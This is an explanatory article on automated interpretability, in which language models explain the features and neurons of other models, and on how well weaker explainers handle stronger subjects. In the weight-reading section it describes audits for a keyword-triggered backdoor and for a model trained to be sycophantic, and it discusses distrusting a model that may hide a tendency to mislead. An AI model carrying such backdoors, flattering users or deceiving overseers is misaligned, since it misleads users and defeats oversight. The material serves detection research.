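# Automated interpretability when the subject model is more capable than the explainer

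## What automated interpretability does and why the explainer may be the weaker model

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain, in plain words, what the internal parts of another neural network do. A neural network chains together many simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers. Its parameters, or weights, describe the connections inside it, and a large language model can have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). Because a training process sets these weights, nobody knows in advance what a given part of the network is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the network's internal parts.

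Researchers used to inspect network components by hand, one at a time. OpenAI published an automated method in 2023, explaining that manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Newer techniques have added to the number of components to inspect. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) notes that these techniques find millions of components, and describes inspecting them as repetitive work that AI agents could do.

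In OpenAI's demonstration, the model that wrote the explanations was far more capable than the model it explained. Developers most want to inspect the newest and most capable models, so it matters in practice whether the method still works when the explainer is the weaker model.

### Activations, neurons and features

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number, high on some texts and near zero on others. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things instead of a single concept, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

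An invented layer with only two neurons computes (4, 3) on a text about ships and (4, −3) on a text about contracts. The two concepts are separate because they lie in different directions, ships along (0.8, 0.6) and contracts along (0.8, −0.6). Anyone who looks only at the first neuron will miss this and conclude that it relates to both ships and contracts, because its value is 4 both times. A feature is a direction that researchers treat as representing one concept, so the activation (4, 3) is five units of the ships feature and none of the contracts feature.

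In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the model's recorded activations. The SAE takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction from a large dictionary, and each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active. Training pushes the sum close to x while keeping most of the f values at zero. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the layer has neurons, since any one text involves only a few of the concepts the model has learned. The SAE produces a long list of numbered directions without names, and it doesn't explain why feature 4,812, for example, is active on some texts and inactive on others.

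### The three roles

Automated interpretability uses three models. The subject model is the one whose internals researchers want to explain. The explainer writes a short explanation of what makes a neuron or feature in the subject model active. The scorer uses that explanation to predict activations, so that researchers can grade the explanation.

To explain the ships feature, the subject model first processes a large set of text excerpts while a program records the feature's activation at every token. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the 2023 work used 50,000 excerpts and gave the explainer the 20 with the strongest activations. The explainer receives words with numbers beside them, such as "ferry" 9, "harbour" 8 and "the" 0, and writes "words to do with ships and ports". The scorer uses this explanation to predict where the feature will be active in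 fresh excerpts with the numbers removed, and a program compares the predictions with the true values. If the feature responds only to vessels in port, the scorer will predict a high value for a schooner in the middle of the Atlantic, but the true value will be zero and the explanation will score lower.

The subject model supplies only numbers and does not explain itself, so all the understanding has to come from the explainer and the scorer. The grade also depends on both of them, since a low grade can mean that the explanation was bad or that the scorer could not use a good one.

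OpenAI had GPT-4 fill both of these roles, with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, as the subject. Atkinson and Feucht repeat an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 has about 1.75 trillion parameters, which would make it more than a thousand times larger than its subject. Most of the explanations still scored poorly.

### A recent case: GPT-6 Astra reads small networks

The explainer is still usually stronger than the model it explains. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is an extreme case. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small neural networks, printed as text, and asked what each network had learned to do. Astra explained these far less capable networks in plain words, but unlike the explainer in the pipeline described above, it read fixed weights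 instead of activations. The researchers knew the right answers, so they needed no scorer. In the headline example, Astra read 17,253 weights without tools and answered, with 99% confidence, that the network played the video game Breakout. The Hindustan Times reported that the models in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tabulates the other reading results. Astra named all four games in the set, the shapes that three small image generators draw, and the training language of three character-level language models. It did less well on a task closer to safety work, which was to tell from the weights which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, had been trained to be sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user whatever the facts). It failed in all four attempts. When Astra could also see the models'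 attention patterns, which show which earlier words a model draws on, for prompts that Astra chose, it succeeded on all three pairs.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the work in a three-day sprint. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game for all 12 networks. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, which rules out guessing from general knowledge about games.

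The same team then tested how much understanding the answers reflected. Each game network takes a ten-by-ten board as input, split into labelled channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so the first layer of weights is close to a picture of where things happen in the game. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) had already raised this objection by using three lines of code to turn that layer into a heatmap, on which a person can spot the Breakout paddle or the Pac-Man maze. To address it, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games, Whac-A-Mole and two they designed themselves. Astra recovered the layouts in every run but mostly missed the rules. For example, it found the nine mole holes but said the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the action "do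 nothing".

The researchers also ran a test closer to an audit, using a pair of language models with 190 million parameters each. One had a hidden fault that made it produce gibberish when given a certain keyword. Astra picked out the faulty model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers had added them only at the end. The second result is weak evidence that Astra did better than guessing. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish. Instead it took some rarely used tokens to be the trigger, when they were probably traces of the gibberish. Its explanation was specific and plausible but false, even though Astra was far more capable than the models it was examining.

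Other tests put the limit in roughly the same region, though not at an exact number of weights. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) built 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters and found that frontier models can read the small ones but cannot yet repair language models. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Both sizes are well below that of the MIT game networks, and the labelled board may account for some of that difference. None of these experiments had a weaker model explain a stronger one, so they can show only how hard explanation is in the more favourable case, where the explainer is not weaker than the subject.

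### Why the order reverses

A developer has no stronger model of its own to explain its newest one. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models, to detect safety problems before and after deployment. For those models, a developer can use an older model, a smaller one, or a copy of the subject as the explainer. A competitor may have a stronger model, but using it would mean handing over detailed recordings of an unreleased model's internals. OpenAI also expected explanations to get better as models became more intelligent. Explainers do improve this way, but subject models improve on the same schedule, and a better explainer does not help much if the model it has to explain is always better still.

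A developer might also choose a weaker explainer on purpose. If the developer worries that the newest model has a hidden tendency to mislead, it has reason not to rely on that model's explanations, or on those of a close relative that shares its training. An older model has a longer record of use, and its developer may have good grounds to think it incapable of subtle deception. This is a precautionary argument, not an experimental finding, and it involves a tradeoff because the explainer that is easiest to trust may also be the least able to interpret the newest model.

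### What "more capable" can mean

The capability gap is how much more capable the subject model is than the explainer or the scorer. It combines several differences that don't necessarily occur together.

Size is the easiest way to compare an explainer with its subject, and probably the least informative. Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, is more than a million times larger than the game networks in the Turing Institute's replication. It named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, against 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled, so it extracted some signal but was wrong in most runs. Kimi-K3 named the right game in 6 of 12 runs, and its successor Kimi-K3.1-Pro in 11 of 12. Being larger than the subject was not enough to name the game reliably, whatever separates these models from Astra.

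An explainer may have less knowledge of the world than its subject. For example, a subject that has learned more organic chemistry than its explainer may have features for types of reaction that the explainer cannot tell apart. The explainer will then probably give a familiar answer instead of the right one. Kundu saw something similar when he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the training language of three small models, one of them trained on Python code and one on Japanese in Roman letters. It answered "English" in all 15 runs. Opus had knowledge of Python but lacked usable evidence, and it defaulted to the most common case, as an explainer that lacks knowledge might also do.

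Reasoning is the ability to work through many dependent steps, and a weaker model may be able to explain more of a stronger model's reasoning than one would expect, because following a solution can be easier than inventing it. Astra can also write the weights of a network from scratch, and Goworek and colleagues asked other models to translate its Breakout network back into ordinary program code. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, produced a program that matched the network in every game state tested, even though Sol's own Breakout network scored 14 points and Astra's about 503. This is the closest the weight-reading work comes to a weaker model explaining something a stronger one made. However, Sol was explaining a small network that Astra had designed to a plan, with only 4% of its weights set, and nothing suggests that Astra's own tangled internals would be as readable.

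The hardest gap to fix is a concept that the explainer does not have. A developer can supply missing knowledge by adding a textbook chapter to the explainer's prompt, but no such chapter exists for a concept that nobody has named. OpenAI acknowledged this limit of its method, noting that a neuron might represent a concept that humans do not understand or have no words for. It also reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand, even though the subject was GPT-2, a weaker model.

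### The explainer's gap and the scorer's gap

The explainer and the scorer can each be weaker than the subject model by a different amount, with different consequences. Suppose the subject has a feature for proof steps that rely on a × b = b × a when the author has not shown that this holds. An explainer that knows too little algebra looks at the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly and writes "algebra proofs". This explanation is too broad, and a competent scorer will reveal that by predicting activity on thousands of algebra proofs without such a step, where the feature is inactive.

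If a human expert writes the correct explanation but the scorer is too weak at algebra to tell which steps contain the error, the scorer will predict badly. The correct explanation then gets a low score, and a developer who keeps only high-scoring explanations will discard it. Using a better explainer would not change this.

The scorer may also be weaker than the subject, and cost makes this easy to overlook. The explainer may write one sentence per feature, but the scorer has to work through many excerpts to grade it. OpenAI already called the whole procedure compute-intensive when the subject was GPT-2. With millions of features to grade, a developer has good reason to use the strongest available model for explaining and a cheaper one for scoring. If both models are too weak in the same area, a bad explanation can go unnoticed. For example, the explainer might write "algebra proofs" for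 a feature that responds to only some of them, and the scorer might then mark every algebra proof as active. If the test set consists mostly of recipes and news reports, the vague explanation will still score well.

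## Writing the explanation and what it asks of the explainer

To explain a feature, the explainer gets only a few dozen short passages in which the feature was active, with the active words marked, and has to work out what they have in common. A program prepares these passages, and how it does so can make the explainer's task much easier or harder.

### Preparing the passages

The first choice is the corpus, the text that researchers run through the subject model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens from a public training corpus. For one of their subject models, Google's Gemma 2 9B, they used an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30% of these features were active no more than 200 times in the sample, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data,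 the shares fell to 15% and 1%.

An explainer cannot describe a feature if no passage in the corpus activates it. Researchers choose the corpus based on what they think the subject may have learned, and they are more likely to leave something out when the subject is highly capable. For example, a feature for one rare type of organic reaction will probably stay inactive through 10 million tokens of ordinary web pages.

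The program then selects passages for each feature. The 2023 work used the ones with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from all the passages that activate a feature, strongly or weakly. One Gemma feature was active on "buffer" but also on "buff" and on the name of the television character Buffy. When the explainer saw only the strongest passages, it wrote about buffers as things that separate or protect. When it saw a random sample of active passages, it included the other words, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. (The detection score measures how accurately a scorer, using the explanation, tells passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Guessing gives about 0.5.)

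Random sampling made the explanation worse for another feature, which had to do with food. From the strongest passages, the explainer correctly described food and eating and scored 0.89, but from the random sample it wrote about words near prepositions and articles and scored 0.54. Weakly activating passages show more of what a feature responds to but add noise, so the explainer has to recognise a pattern despite the exceptions. Sampling across the whole range of activation strengths raised the median detection score only from 0.72 to 0.74, and Paulo and colleagues reported this test for only one explainer, which had 70 billion parameters. For a smaller explainer, the added noise might outweigh the benefit of broader coverage.

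Next the program cuts the passages to length and marks the active tokens. OpenAI's 2023 prompt listed every token with its activation beside it, which breaks up the text. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), a Transluce study, Choi, Huang and colleagues left the text whole and put brackets around the most active tokens. The explanations scored higher, which suggests that some of the explainer's earlier errors came from difficulty reading the prompt.

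The length of a passage limits which patterns the explainer can find. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens, one or two sentences, and acknowledged that this makes features with complex patterns harder to identify. If a feature is active on the conclusion of an argument whose flaw lies a page earlier, the passage won't contain the flaw. A longer passage would, but the explainer would then have to find the flaw among hundreds of irrelevant words. Even the explainer with 70 billion parameters did no better with passages of 64 tokens, and its median detection score was 0.70 instead of 0.74.

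### Finding the common thread

The explainer receives the marked passages together with instructions and usually a worked example. Paulo and colleagues asked for one short description of the pattern, not a list of possible explanations. In their worked example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the right answer is that they are common idioms. The explainer needs to know enough English to recognise them as idioms, because their literal meanings are unrelated.

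The explainer also has to choose how broad the description should be. In a 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it also covers passages where the feature is inactive, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it misses the passages with "won't". The prompt does little to discourage the broad answer, because it contains only passages that activate the feature and no examples of "stop" where the feature is inactive. A capable explainer may notice that a negation always comes first, but a weaker one will probably describe only the marked word. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), the paper behind OpenAI's method, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues noted that even GPT-4 had this problem when explaining GPT-2's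 neurons.

Newer explainers still make such errors. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the autumn 2025 round of the AI safety research programme SPAR, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 explain features of Gemma 2 2B. They checked the first 50 explanations by hand and rejected 19:

- Seven had the wrong breadth, mostly because the explainer had seen only strong activations and no counterexamples.
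- Seven described the input, although the feature had more to do with what the model was about to write.
- Three were unclear or too long. One took 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, where 14 words were enough.
- Two were false.

In one of the false explanations, Haiku 4.5 described a feature for tokens ending in "u" as a detector of short substrings. In another, it said a feature responds to the preposition "on", when the feature responds to nouns about television. Both times, it had picked up a surface pattern that happened to appear in the passages. Haiku 4.5 is much more capable than Gemma 2 2B, so the 38% failure rate is for a strong explainer and a weak subject. But the sample is small and comes from a single layer, and the two researchers judged the explanations by their own criteria.

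*NeuronScope* (2026) argues that existing methods produce vague generalisations because they force one description onto neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A more capable explainer may not help much with these neurons, because the instruction to write one short description rules out the correct answer.

The quality of an explanation also depends partly on chance. Choi and colleagues published five descriptions that their explainer wrote for the same neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The passages it was given included a notice in capital letters, a bug report, and text in Russian and Italian. One description mentioned technical information and official documents, and another mentioned stability and reliability. Both had simulation scores below 0.1, meaning that the activations a scorer predicted from them barely correlated with the true ones. A description about the capital letters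 "A" and "B" scored 0.28. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. Only one of the five attempts found the pattern, but one is enough if the scorer can identify it.

Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering did little to help in two 2024 studies. Paulo and colleagues found no significant gain with their largest Llama explainer. Choi and colleagues got lower scores with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and suspected that the reasoning steps made the candidate descriptions less varied. Neither explainer was trained to reason at length, so the results may not hold for current explainers that are.

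### Changing the explainer and keeping the subject fixed

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested explainers of different capability in 2023. They reported that the average score rose with the explainer's capability, although GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. GPT-4 scored higher when OpenAI asked it for possible counterexamples, showed it the neuron's activations on them, and had it revise its explanations.

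In 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written by three language models and a person. Llama 3.1 70B scored the explanations on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. The subject model was evidently Gemma 2 9B, because the scores for the 70B explainer are identical to those for Gemma elsewhere in the paper. The fuzzing score in the table measures whether the scorer can tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones.

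| Explainer | Median detection score | Range for the middle half of features | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.76 |
| Human | 0.74 | 0.64–0.85 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.59–0.81 | 0.70 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.45–0.58 | 0.51 |

The 8B explainer has about a ninth as many parameters as the 70B one, but its median detection score was 0.19 above that of a random explanation, compared with 0.23 for the larger model. The choice of feature mattered far more than the choice of explainer. In an earlier comparison by the same group, on features from GPT-2, better models also wrote better explanations. The models explained 350 features and a person explained only 35, which is too few for a precise ranking.

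Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest model in the 2024 comparison, but it did no better than Llama 3.1 70B. Paulo and colleagues suggest this may be because they had tuned the prompt for Llama. Another possibility is that most features of a 9-billion-parameter model are simple, like one that responds to pronouns, so a more capable explainer has no advantage in describing them.

Better explanations may also not score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to explain 27 features with a full set of tools for testing prompts and steering the model. The researchers' explanations averaged 58% on detection, against 85% for the ones Haiku wrote from passages alone. For one feature, Haiku wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5%. The human explanation added "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the more careful explanations were more accurate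 but harder for the scorer to apply. If that is right, there could be real differences between explainers despite their similar scores in the 2024 comparison. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Haiku throughout, so their study doesn't show how a smaller explainer would have done.

Choi and colleagues showed that training can compensate for a considerable difference in explainer size. They wanted descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the feedforward layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and a large explainer would have been too expensive. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, treating strong positive and strong negative activations separately. A scorer they had trained picked the best candidate in each case, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those. With 50 candidates, the fine-tuned explainer reached a score that the original would have needed about 150 to reach. The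 team then used the fine-tuned explainer's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as the subject. This copy scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

Descriptions from the GPT-4o-mini explainer averaged 0.61 on 100 neurons, compared with 0.55 for those from a human expert, who could see their scores on a separate set of passages and revise them. The explainer still scored slightly higher, 0.38 to 0.34, with a scorer that the team had not trained on machine-written descriptions.

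Training on a few thousand descriptions can teach a small model where to look in a passage and how to word an answer, but it is unlikely to teach the model organic chemistry. This kind of training should therefore help a lot when an explainer mainly lacks skill at the task, and probably much less when it lacks knowledge that the subject model has.

### A weak explainer on a weak subject

None of these comparisons involved an explainer that was clearly less capable than its subject. The closest cases are Llama 3.1 8B explaining Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B explaining its own neurons. Both subjects are from 2024 and far less capable than current leading models. The experiments show that a small explainer loses little on features from such models, but it could lose much more on features from a stronger subject.

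Suppose a small subject model has 100 features, of which 95 concern ordinary words and topics and five require specialist knowledge. A strong explainer scores 0.75 on all of them. A weak one scores 0.75 on the ordinary features and 0.50, or chance, on the specialist ones, so its average is about 0.74, almost the same as the strong explainer's. If a more capable subject has 40 specialist features out of 100, the strong explainer still averages 0.75 but the weak one falls to 0.65. The difference between them is now eight times as large, although neither explainer has changed. These numbers are invented, and the example doesn't show whether more capable models have more specialist features.

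Paulo and colleagues argued that explaining a feature by the inputs that activate it requires the explainer to approximate the computation that leads up to the feature, which may be hard when the subject is highly capable and working on a difficult task. They did not test this claim. A direct test would have a weak and a strong explainer each describe features from a weak and a strong subject, then check whether the explainers differ more on the stronger subject.

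### Giving the explainer better evidence

A developer who can't use a stronger explainer may be able to make the task easier, for example by showing the explainer what a feature does to the subject's output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that leads the model to write words associated with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. To explain features like this, they artificially raised each feature's activation and listed the tokens whose probability increased the most. If the list contains "one", "4" and "10", the explainer only has to recognise numbers. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable explanations for many Gemma 2 9B features that were hard to explain from passages. The approach worked better in later layers, probably because they are closer to the output.

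Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, instead traced what makes a feature active. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation of a whole feedforward layer, so that researchers can follow how features in one layer affect features in a later one. In its simplest form, the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is:

contribution = a × (d · e)

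Here a is the activation of the earlier feature, d is the direction it writes into the model's running state, and e is the direction the later feature reads from that state. If a is 4 and d · e is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later one's input. The value of a depends on the text, but d · e depends only on the weights. A similar calculation gives the contribution of each earlier word that reaches the feature through attention.

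Their CircuitLens method uses these contributions to edit the passages before the explainer sees them. It keeps the token that activated the feature and the words that contributed strongly, and masks the rest. One Gemma 2 2B feature was active on words such as "on" and on certain verbs, in sentences about star clusters and tunnelling mechanisms. An explainer shown the full passages might well write something about astronomy or physics. The researchers also traced which of the subject's next words the feature had influenced, and the edited passages were reduced to fragments such as "work … conducted on the basis", where the pattern is easier to see.

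CircuitLens also groups the passages according to which earlier features and attention heads contributed to them. It measures the overlap between two passages by dividing the number of shared contributors by the total number of distinct ones. The explainer describes each group separately and then combines the descriptions, so it never has to find a single pattern across unrelated uses. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, features had an average of 4.5 groups. *NeuronScope* similarly divides the work of explaining neurons. One language model proposes broad explanations, others split and group them, and another refines the results against the recorded activations.

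CircuitLens produced far fewer descriptions that completely failed to convey what activates a feature than methods that use activations alone. With a corpus of 24 million tokens, it remained competitive with a standard method that had used 2.3 billion. However, Golimblevskaia and colleagues did not vary the explainer's capability, so the benefit for a weaker explainer is an inference from how the method works. A simple test would be to give the masked passages to an 8B and a 70B explainer and check whether the difference between them shrinks. Even with masking, the explainer has to name the pattern, which it can't do if it lacks the concept.

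Some features don't need an explainer. WeightLens, the other method in *Circuit Insights*, compares the direction a feature reads with the vector for each token in the vocabulary and picks the tokens that match unusually well. It adds candidates from strongly connected earlier features, runs every candidate through the subject model, and keeps those that activate the feature. The resulting word lists matched or beat ordinary explanations on most measures, but they more often missed the role of context. The method found a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary explanations also tended to be poor for the remaining features, which are the ones where a developer most needs help.

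Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, took a similar approach with SAE features, without a corpus or an explainer. For each feature, they calculated which input tokens it responds to and which output tokens it promotes, and took the top ten. A feature counted as semantic if these tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed had "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest" among its top tokens. Judged by their output tokens, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed, though these shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection.

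Two checks support the classification. A 70-billion-parameter language model judged the same features without seeing the labels and agreed closely with the classification (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Liu and Deng also switched off individual features and measured the effect on the token each feature was supposed to promote. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, this effect was larger than the effect of switching off a comparable feature that had failed the test.

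The weights can therefore reveal the meaning of a feature that stands for a word or a small family of words, however capable the explainer is. A weak explainer could probably have described these features from passages too. A feature for an unjustified step in a proof would have no such family of words. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can also direct the model's attention from one part of a text to another without corresponding to any recognisable token. A list of tokens would not help an explainer describe such a feature.

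## Whether more capable models have parts that are harder to explain

An explainer that can describe features for words and topics may still fail on a feature for an unjustified step in a proof. This matters more if such features become more common or harder to explain as models improve, because the explainer then has to improve too. Otherwise, a developer can use the same explainer for every new model and only has to run it for longer.

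Online commenters disagreed about this as soon as OpenAI published its method in 2023. One wrote that explaining a model takes a larger model. Another replied that an explainer needs some minimum capability, but saw no obvious reason for that minimum to rise with the size of the subject. A larger subject has more neurons and more circuits (groups of neurons that carry out a task together), so explaining all of them takes longer, but no single explanation has to be more complex.

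The first commenter thought a larger and smarter mind probably uses more sophisticated algorithms, so analysing it takes proportionally more intelligence. In this commenter's experience, less practised debaters often hear "if A then B" as "A and B", or only as "B". They take in the pieces of an argument but miss how they fit together, and a weak explainer might do the same with a strong model. Neither commenter offered measurements.

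### Breaking a network into small pieces

The defender of the fixed threshold answered that a listener who can't follow "if A then B" can learn it in steps, as long as they understand "not" and "or". The statement means the same as "not A, or B", so a teacher can introduce "not A", let the listener get used to it under the name C, and then say "C or B".

The same argument applies to an idealised network in which every neuron performs one elementary operation on two neurons in the layer below. A description in terms of the original input could involve up to 2⁶ = 64 values for a neuron in layer 6, and up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, for a neuron in layer 32. But if the explainer already has a name for every neuron in layer 31, it can describe the neuron in layer 32 as one operation on two named neurons, which is no harder than explaining the one in layer 6.

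This argument depends on the explainer already understanding every earlier layer, and small errors make that hard. If each explanation is correct 98% of the time when the explanations it builds on are correct, a chain of six is entirely correct 89% of the time, but a chain of 32 only 52% of the time. With the 38% failure rate that Parkhamchuk and Payne found for Claude Haiku 4.5, a chain of six would be entirely correct about 6% of the time. A deeper subject model therefore requires a more accurate explainer, even if no single step is harder. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that mistakes are never corrected. An explainer that misreads a neuron in layer 10 may go back and correct the mistake when the neurons in layer 11 don't make sense.

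Real neurons also have far more than two inputs. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL can receive contributions from almost all of the model's 307,200 neurons. Some evidence suggests that only a small share of them matter at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. This makes it more practical to trace a computation through neurons. However, even a small circuit can contain neurons that are hard to describe in words.

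Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't apply to the standard pipeline, which never breaks the network into steps. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their method explains a neuron only as a function of the original text, so the explainer has to account for all the earlier layers at once. CircuitLens comes closer to explaining the network in steps, because it traces how earlier features contribute to a later one. A developer who wants to rely on a fixed threshold would have to use a method like this and explain the layers in order.

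### Scores fell as OpenAI's subject models grew

The 2023 project included experiments with subject models of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht write that its explanation scores "plummet" as the subject gets larger. OpenAI itself says the technique works poorly for larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

Scores fell even though the explainer, GPT-4, was OpenAI's most capable model at the time and stronger than its subjects. The fall does not by itself show that smarter models need smarter explainers, because several things other than capability could have caused it.

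One is depth, since larger models usually have more layers and scores also fell from earlier to later layers within a single model. Suppose that neurons in the first 12 layers of any model score 0.3 on average, and neurons in all later layers score 0.1. A 12-layer model then averages 0.3 and a 48-layer model 0.15, although no layer has become harder to explain. Later layers may be harder to explain because they do more sophisticated work, but the average score doesn't show whether that is the reason.

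Another possible cause is that neurons are the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to match the predictions better, and repeated the process. Using the same explainer and subject model, the resulting directions in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This doesn't show that everything in the layer can be explained this well, because the search looked for directions that are easy to explain, but it does show that low neuron scores can be misleading. If larger models mix more meanings into each neuron, their neurons will score lower even if each meaning is easy to explain.

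Scores also depend on the test passages. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Scores were better when the researchers combined random passages with strongly activating ones. If neurons in larger models respond to rarer things, a random sample will contain even fewer of their activations, and scores will probably fall even if the explanations are just as good.

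Bills and colleagues raised scores by training models with a different activation function, the formula that converts a neuron's total input into its activation. How easy a model is to explain therefore depends partly on design choices that have little to do with its capability.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine image models and found no decline in interpretability with size. It measured how much explanations of individual units helped people understand them, using more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. Interpretability didn't improve with larger models or larger training sets either. The people interpreting the large models were no more capable than those interpreting the small ones, so the result fits the idea that an explainer needs a fixed level of capability, whatever the model's size. But people can recognise most of what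 an image model recognises, so the result may not carry over to models that know things their explainers don't.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) by Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire. He argued that researchers can understand most neurons in modern language models directly, without first training an SAE to separate their meanings.

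Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model with 32 billion parameters. The audit treated each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but has left the details to a companion paper.

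Cammarata thinks that a neuron's seemingly random mixture of meanings is mostly the result of how it grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the neuron after training may find no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

He also argues that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He trained versions of InceptionV1, an early image model, across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. He found the networks broadly legible at every size, and design affected legibility more than size did. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After he added newer architectural improvements, keeping the model size and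 training data the same, 99–100% of them were. This fits evidence from 2023 that a model's design can make its neurons harder to explain.

### Which explainer did the audit use?

In his summary of the audit, Cammarata credits better tools and modern models but doesn't name an explainer. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he worked alongside modern AI tools. Dean Ball writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that frontier agents could do much of this kind of analysis on a large scale. The tools made mistakes. One looked only at the text before each activation, so it listed unrelated jobs for a neuron about the Titanic when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

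A researcher with AI tools from late 2026 is almost certainly a stronger explainer than Qwen3-32B, which came out in 2025. Kimi K3 is a closer match, but it did much worse than GPT-6 Astra in the Turing Institute's weight-reading experiments. The audit is therefore evidence about whether a larger model's parts are simple once understood, not about whether an explainer weaker than the subject could have worked them out.

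### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata contrasts his estimate for Qwen3-32B with the 2023 project's finding that about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable by its most generous measure. The two audits differ in their subject models, their tools and what they counted, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also pointed out, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that the larger model is more than 50 times easier to explain. Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

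| Audit | Subject model | Unit and criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

Most of the increase happened without any change of subject model. Better tools and a different criterion each explain some of it. The 2023 criterion was the simulation score, which can be low even for a neuron with one main meaning. For example, the Titanic neuron also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. A scorer that has only the explanation "the Titanic" will miss these, which lowers the correlation, even though a person looking at the strong activations would say that the neuron has one main meaning.

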